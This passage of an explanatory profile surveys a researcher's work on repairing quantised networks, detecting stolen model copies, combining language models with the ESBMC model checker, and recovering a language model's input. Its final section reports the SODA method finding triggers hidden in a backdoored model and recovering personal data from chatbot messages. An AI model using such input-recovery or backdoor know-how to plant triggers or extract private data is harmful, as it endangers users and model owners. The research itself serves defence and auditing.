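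QNNRepair then takes the highest-ranked neurons one at a time. It requires the corrected sum to be positive for each image on which the neuron should be active but isn't, and negative where the neuron should be inactive. A solver looks for weights that meet these conditions while keeping the largest change to any weight as small as possible.

In an invented example, a neuron has weights 1 and −1 and receives the inputs 2 and 3. Its sum is −1, so it is inactive, but the same neuron in the original network is active. Adding an amount d to both weights raises the sum by 5d, so any d above 0.2 reactivates the neuron. With hundreds of images, the conditions may conflict and have no solution. The published conditions cover only the images on which the two versions of the neuron disagree, so a correction can still disrupt the neuron's behaviour on other images, though keeping the changes small makes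 this less likely.

The table gives the best result for each network:

| Network | Original | Quantised | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (ImageNet) | 71.80% | 65.86% | 70.77% |
| VGGNet (CIFAR-10) | 78.67% | 78.57% | 79.29% |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 79.32% | 79.16% | 79.20% |
| Conv3 (CIFAR-10) | 66.48% | 66.20% | 66.46% |
| Conv5 (CIFAR-10) | 72.90% | 72.64% | 72.58% |

Only MobileNetV2 had lost much accuracy, and the repair recovered about five-sixths of that loss by changing ten neurons. The other four networks had lost less than 0.3 percentage points, so their results are weak evidence of how well the method works. Conv5 ended up slightly worse than before.

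Fault localisation contributed little to the main result, so the benefit on MobileNetV2 seems to come mainly from the weight correction. When Song and colleagues picked ten MobileNetV2 neurons at random, the repaired network reached 70.75%, just 0.02 points less than with the best fault localisation ranking. The ranking made a large difference in one test on Conv3, where repairing 30 neurons gave 59.50% with it and 32.42% without it, but both figures are well below the unrepaired network's 66.20%.

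Song and colleagues also report accuracy 24% higher than that of SQuant, a rival method. QNNRepair is much slower, though, and needs some images, while SQuant needs none. Solving for one layer of 512 neurons took nine hours, and the solver found no solution for about 9% of the neurons. Sun has continued to work on repair, and dblp lists three further papers from 2024 on repairing or debugging networks, including *VeRe*, which uses verification to guide the repair.

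### Testing whether a model is a copy

DeepJudge is a tool for copyright protection, the example Sun gave in his 2024 talk. He developed it with Jialuo Chen and Jingyi Wang of Zhejiang University, who also worked with him on RobOT. Large models are expensive to train and can be stolen in several ways. A thief with access to the weights can fine-tune the model on new data, or prune it by removing small weights and then retraining. A thief who can only send queries can train an imitation on the model's answers, which is called extraction.

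Owners can protect a model with a watermark, a secret pattern added during training, but this means changing the model, and the pattern may not survive. In one experiment, a watermarked model gave the secret response every time, while extracted copies gave it less than 1% of the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, instead compare the behaviour of the two finished models on specially chosen inputs, using six measures of distance:

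| Measure | What it compares | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness distance | Accuracy on adversarial examples made for the owner's model | Labels |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | Output probabilities | Probabilities |
| Neuron output distance | Values of individual neurons | Internal |
| Neuron activation distance | Whether individual neurons exceed a threshold | Internal |
| Layer output distance | Values across a whole layer | Internal |
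| Layer activation distance | Average activation distance across a layer | Internal |

In the black-box setting, the investigator can only query the suspect model, so only the first two measures are available. The test inputs are adversarial examples that fool the owner's model. A copy has nearly the same boundaries between classes, so it tends to make the same mistakes, while an independently trained model usually gets these inputs right. In the white-box setting, the investigator can also see the suspect model's neurons. DeepJudge then creates an input for each neuron by altering an ordinary input until the neuron's value passes a threshold based on its highest value in training. Two unrelated models are unlikely to respond similarly to such extreme inputs.

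To decide how small a distance is suspicious, DeepJudge needs a group of models known to be independent. It calculates a lower bound on their distances from the owner's model at the 99% confidence level, then multiplies that bound by 0.9 for black-box measures or 0.6 for white-box ones. Each measure votes "copy" if the suspect's distance is at or below this threshold, and the verdict is "copy" if more than half of the measures do so. With only two black-box measures, both have to vote "copy".

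On CIFAR-10, for example, independent models had an average robustness distance of about 0.92, above the threshold of 0.816. Copies with 60% of their weights pruned averaged 0.318, so they were easy to identify.

Chen and colleagues tried DeepJudge on more than 300 models for recognising images or speech. It separated fine-tuned and pruned copies from independent models in both settings. It also detected the copies made by two of three extraction methods. It missed the third method's copies on all three datasets where they tried that method, but those copies were 15 to 55 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Chen and colleagues argue that such copies are little threat to the owner, and that a thief faces a dilemma because a better imitation is easier to detect.

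The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the method is reliable. The thresholds were set using the same independent models that served as the control group, so those models were almost bound to be classified correctly. They also had the same architecture as the owner's model, which may not be true of a suspect model in a real dispute.

Chen and colleagues found that a thief who knows how DeepJudge works can retrain a copy to get past the black-box measures. The white-box measures still identified these copies, but an owner may have no way to inspect a rival's neurons. The black-box measures worked again with new test inputs, though they don't apply when a thief adapts the model to a task with a different number of classes.

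According to *DeepTaster* (2022), DeepJudge also depends on a model's architecture, so it cannot recognise a copy that a thief has moved to a different architecture. *Holmes* (2025) reports that fingerprinting methods, the wider family, including DeepJudge, that identifies a model by its existing behaviour, can label a model as stolen when it is not. Its experiment tests dataset inference, which looks for traces of the owner's training data, so the result is only indirect evidence about DeepJudge.

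*FIT-Print* (2025) warns that a dishonest owner could prepare a fingerprint that also matches other people's independent models and then claim them as copies. DeepJudge may be open to the same abuse, because the owner supplies the data from which it builds the tests. When Chen and colleagues allowed the adversarial changes to be three times as large, the average robustness distance of independent models fell from about 0.92 to 0.57, which shows how much the choice of inputs matters. A court or arbitrator would therefore need to control how the test inputs and thresholds were chosen. It would also need other evidence of who trained a model first, since a small distance between two models doesn't show which is the original.

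## Combining language models with program verification

Sun's collaboration with Lucas Cordeiro at Manchester, which produced QNNRepair, also covers ordinary programs. Cordeiro leads the development of ESBMC, a bounded model checker that he began as a doctoral student in Southampton and first published in 2009. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey of the tool's history, reports that the tool shares its origins with CBMC, which Sun used to generate avionics tests. Sun and Cordeiro have continued to publish together since Sun moved to MBZUAI.

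### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker turns a question about a program into a question about a formula. It unrolls each loop into a fixed number of copies, so that every execution has a limited length. It then describes an execution as a series of states, each consisting of the current position in the code and the values of all the variables. For executions of up to k states, the formula is:

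I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

Here ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". I(s₁) means that the program can start in state s₁, T(s₁, s₂) means that it can move from s₁ to s₂ in one step, and φ(s) means that state s satisfies the property. ESBMC passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. If the solver finds such values, they make up a counterexample. If it proves that there are none, no execution within the bound violates the property.

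Here is an invented C function that looks up one of five scores:

```c
int score(int n) {
    int scores[5] = {3, 1, 4, 1, 5};
    if (n >= 0 && n <= 5)
        return scores[n];
    return -1;
}
```

C numbers array elements from 0, so the valid positions are 0 to 4, but the test also allows n = 5. ESBMC treats n as an unknown. To find an access beyond the end of the array, the solver looks for a value with n ≥ 0, n ≤ 5 and n ≥ 5. The only solution is 5, so the counterexample is a call to the function with n = 5.

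### The repair loop

Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A New Era in Software Security*, used counterexamples like this one to guide a language model. Sun and Cordeiro were two of the six authors. Their tool, ESBMC-AI, works as follows:

1. ESBMC checks the program.
2. If it finds a violation, ESBMC-AI puts the code, the counterexample and the line number into a prompt that experts have written for that type of fault.
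3. The language model returns a revised program.
4. ESBMC checks the revised program, and the loop repeats if there is still a violation.

For the function above, the model would receive a report that the array access on line 4 can exceed the upper bound when n is 5. It might then change `n <= 5` to `n < 5`. The revised function would pass because no value is both below 5 and at least 5, so the solver would find no violation.

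To show why a model might need this help, Tihanyi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a program that squares 456,533 and stores the result in a 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. The model calculated the square as 208,598,234,889, but its answer was still that the result would fit. After receiving ESBMC's overflow report, it switched to a larger integer type.

Tihanyi and colleagues released the paper in May 2023 and revised it in June 2024. The figures below all come from the revision, which used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released only in 2024. The programs came from FormAI, a collection of 112,000 C programs generated by AI. ESBMC found violations in 31,801 of the 50,000 programs that the team selected. They reviewed 1,337 attempted repairs by hand:

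| Fault | Repairs reviewed | Passed after one attempt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 95.6% |
| Buffer overflow in `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 91.4% |
| Buffer overflow in `fscanf` | 241 | 220 | 91.3% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86.5% |
| Use of a null pointer | 229 | 184 | 80.3% |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 71.2% |
| Memory never released | 187 | 91 | 48.7% |
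| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 41.0% |

(The shares follow from the counts. Two of the published percentages are about a point lower, and the paper's text swaps the rates for the two array faults.)

Overall, 78% of the repairs passed. Errors at the lower bound usually came from code that removes the last character of a line without checking whether the line is empty, so models only had to add that check. For errors at the upper bound, models often just made the array one element longer. In one program, this lengthened an array from 80 elements to 81, but the index could still run past the end. Repairing an overflow in an addition often exposed another in the next calculation, and a second round of the loop raised the success rate for addition overflows to 88%.

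The models repaired 80% to 90% of faults with the counterexamples and 31% to 37% without them, but Tihanyi and colleagues do not describe the sample or the prompts behind this comparison. The programs were also short, at roughly 80 lines each, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates are a poor guide to what current models can repair.

The method has continued to develop, mostly without Sun. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, from May 2024, applied it to about 81,000 programs that implement neural networks. Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues (2025) presented a version of the original paper at a conference on software testing. It describes the same 50,000-program evaluation but does not list Sun as an author. Dantas and colleagues survey newer work in which language models also propose loop invariants, statements that stay true on every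 pass through a loop and can help a checker prove a property. The survey reports a first industrial deployment of ESBMC within an AI agent system, in a project with NVIDIA. Cordeiro, who co-wrote the survey, has a commercial interest in ESBMC because he co-founded the spin-off company VeriBee.

### What a successful check proves

A program that passes has no violation of the checked properties within the bound. According to the published settings for these experiments, ESBMC followed each loop for only one pass, stopped after ten seconds, and did not check whether one pass was enough. Suppose a loop adds up the five scores but runs six times by mistake. It reads past the end of the array only on the sixth pass, so a check with these settings would miss the fault. The team had labeled the original programs using a stronger check, with no fixed bound and a time limit of 500 seconds.

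ESBMC can sometimes remove the bound through k-induction. It proves that a property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. Together, these two proofs cover executions of any length, but the second may fail even for a correct program.

The result also depends on which properties the user selects. By default, ESBMC checks pointer safety, array bounds, division by zero and any assertions the programmer has written. Tihanyi and colleagues also switched on checks for overflow and memory leaks. None of these checks would reveal that a program calculates the wrong tax or lets an attacker insert commands into a database query.

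A pass also doesn't show that the repaired program still does its original job. A model could repair the score function by giving the array a sixth element. C would set the new element to 0, every access would be within bounds, and ESBMC would accept the program. But a request for score number 5, which doesn't exist, would return 0 when it should return −1 to signal an error.

No program can decide in general whether two other programs behave identically, so Tihanyi and colleagues relied on human reviewers. They report, for example, that all 160 successful `scanf` repairs preserved the program's behaviour. They also compared the number of independent paths through the code before and after each repair, since a large change may indicate damage. This test is weak, because adding a sixth score would not change the number of paths.

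### Checking Python programs

*ESBMC-Python* (Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues, 2024) extended the checker to Python. Sun and Cordeiro were co-authors, and the Ethereum Foundation paid for the work.

The checker needs the type of every variable to translate a program into a formula. C programmers declare these types, but Python programmers usually leave them out, and the interpreter assigns them as the program runs. Python does allow optional annotations, such as `n: int` for an integer. ESBMC-Python infers the missing types, adds them to a tree that represents the program, and translates the tree into the form that ESBMC uses for other languages. The rest of the process is the same as for C.

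The team wrote 85 small test programs, some with deliberate violations. ESBMC-Python classified all of them correctly, taking about 30 milliseconds each. The team designed each program around a feature the tool supports, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on larger software.

ESBMC-Python's discovery of a fault in the Ethereum consensus specification is better evidence that the tool is useful. The specification sets out the rules by which computers on the Ethereum blockchain network agree on its state, and its Python functions already had type annotations. ESBMC-Python found that one function, which calculates integer square roots, could divide by zero. Adding one to the largest number its type can hold gives zero, and the function later divided by the result. The maintainers confirmed and fixed the fault. The 2024 tool covered only part of Python, though, and had no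 models of the AI libraries that many programs use.

### Writing software requirements

dblp lists eleven works by Sun from 2025, six of which mention language models in their titles. In most of these, the model helps with a software engineering task, and a formal checker isn't always involved.

One such task is writing a software requirements specification, the document that sets out what a system must do. Zhu, Cordeiro and Sun (2025), in *ReqInOne*, present a tool that drafts this document from ordinary text, such as meeting transcripts. An earlier method had asked GPT-4 to write the whole document at once. ReqInOne divides the work into three parts:

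- **Summary.** The model writes the introduction, the list of users, the use cases and the glossary, one section at a time.
- **Extraction.** It lists the requirements in a standard form, "The [subject] shall [action] [object], when [condition]". For each one, it has to identify the passage it came from and give a reason for including it, which is meant to discourage invented requirements.
- **Classification.** It labels each requirement as functional (something the system does) or non-functional (a quality such as security or speed), with 11 types of non-functional requirement. The prompt contains definitions, typical keywords and labelled examples.

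Three software engineering experts rated five specifications on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. ReqInOne produced three, using GPT-4o and two small open models. The others came from the earlier GPT-4 method and an entry-level engineer. The GPT-4o version scored highest on four of the five criteria. It received 4.2 for internal consistency and 3.2 for completeness, compared with 3.8 and 3.0 for the engineer. Its clearest advantage was that it traced requirements to their source, which neither the engineer nor the earlier method did clearly.

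With three raters and one document per method, differences of 0.2 or 0.4 points could easily be due to chance. The comparison with the earlier method also changes both the design and the model, since ReqInOne used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. A fairer test of the three-part design would have given GPT-4o the single prompt as well. The ratings of individual requirements provide some evidence for the design. ReqInOne did best overall with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and beat the GPT-4 method on most criteria, but it had the worst ratings of all with a DeepSeek model of the same size.

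Zhu and colleagues tested the classification step on more data. They compared it with NoRBERT, an existing classifier, using the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most members of a class and rarely includes others by mistake. On PROMISE, the dataset on which NoRBERT was trained, both scored 0.90 for functional requirements and 0.93 for non-functional ones. On 200 requirements that the team took from 22 other specifications, ReqInOne with GPT-4o scored 0.86 for both classes, while NoRBERT scored 0.59 and 0.74. This is the paper's most convincing result, although classifying requirements is much easier than finding all of them.

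ReqInOne's output is in English, so a checker like ESBMC can't use it directly. Someone would still have to turn the sentences into formal properties, as the engineers did in Sun's avionics project. Zhu and colleagues plan to add automatic validation of the requirements. *Agent4RE* (2026), a system from other researchers that cites ReqInOne, starts one stage earlier, with one language model interviewing another that plays a stakeholder. Further models then refine the requirements and write the specification.

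### Drone tests and worst-case inputs

Sun has also used language models to choose tests for drones. Fuzzing tools run a system on large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail, but a drone's possible commands and surroundings are too varied to explore at random. *SAFLITE* (2024), which Sun wrote with Taohong Zhu and others at Manchester, describes an add-on for existing fuzzing tools. It gives a language model the aim of the test and the drone's current state, and the model rates how relevant each candidate test is. The team tried it with fuzzing tools for ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used drone control systems, and reports an improvement over one of those tools, PGFuzz. The model only helps to choose the tests, so a poor rating wastes time but can't make an unsafe drone pass a test it should fail.

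In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Daniel Koh, Yannic Noller, Corina Păsăreanu and Adrians Skapars studied how language models can describe the inputs that make a program run for longest. Insertion sort, for example, does the most work on a list in reverse order, so for three numbers the constraints are x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₃. Conventional tools can derive such constraints by exploring a program's possible paths, but the number of paths usually grows very quickly with the size of the input. The team trained a model with 3 billion parameters to produce the constraints, using an SMT solver to guide the training. The model did better than others of its size and some much larger ones.

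### Recovering a language model's input

Sun's other main project with Cordeiro since the move to MBZUAI concerns the security of language models. Suppose someone publishes harmful text and claims that a company's model wrote it. The company could investigate by looking for an input that makes the model produce exactly that text. *Was it Slander?* (2024) introduced this problem and tried search methods such as genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine candidate inputs. These methods were not effective at recovering the exact input.

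*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. Together, the logits contain far more information about the input than the chosen token does. Trying every input is still impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens.

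Their algorithm, SODA, needs access to the model's weights. It replaces each unknown token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, starting with equal weights. It runs the model on these mixtures, measures how far the output is from the target, and uses the gradient to adjust the mixtures. After each step, it picks the token with the greatest weight at each position and stops if those tokens reproduce the target. If the search gets stuck, SODA eventually starts again from random mixtures.

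In a later revision of the paper, Skapars and colleagues report that SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next best method. This figure is for TinyStories, a very small model that writes children's stories. Longer inputs and larger vocabularies made recovery much harder:

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
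|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33 million | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Natural sentences of up to 17 tokens were sometimes recoverable, but most real prompts are far longer.

SODA's recovery rate also depends heavily on access to the logits. On TinyStories, it recovered 99.9% of inputs of up to three tokens from the full logits for a single output token. With only the output text, it recovered 0.7% from one token and 16.7% from a hundred, so someone with only a screenshot of a conversation would learn little from this method.

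Skapars and colleagues also tried SODA on three security problems. It found six triggers that an attacker had hidden in a corrupted model, and 139 tokens of personal information in a dataset of 5,000 synthetic messages to a chatbot. For disputed outputs, it gave no false positives when the logits were available, meaning that every input that reproduced them was the true one. A company could use such a match to confirm that its model wrote a text, but failing to find one would not prove that the model didn't write it, because SODA can miss an input that exists.
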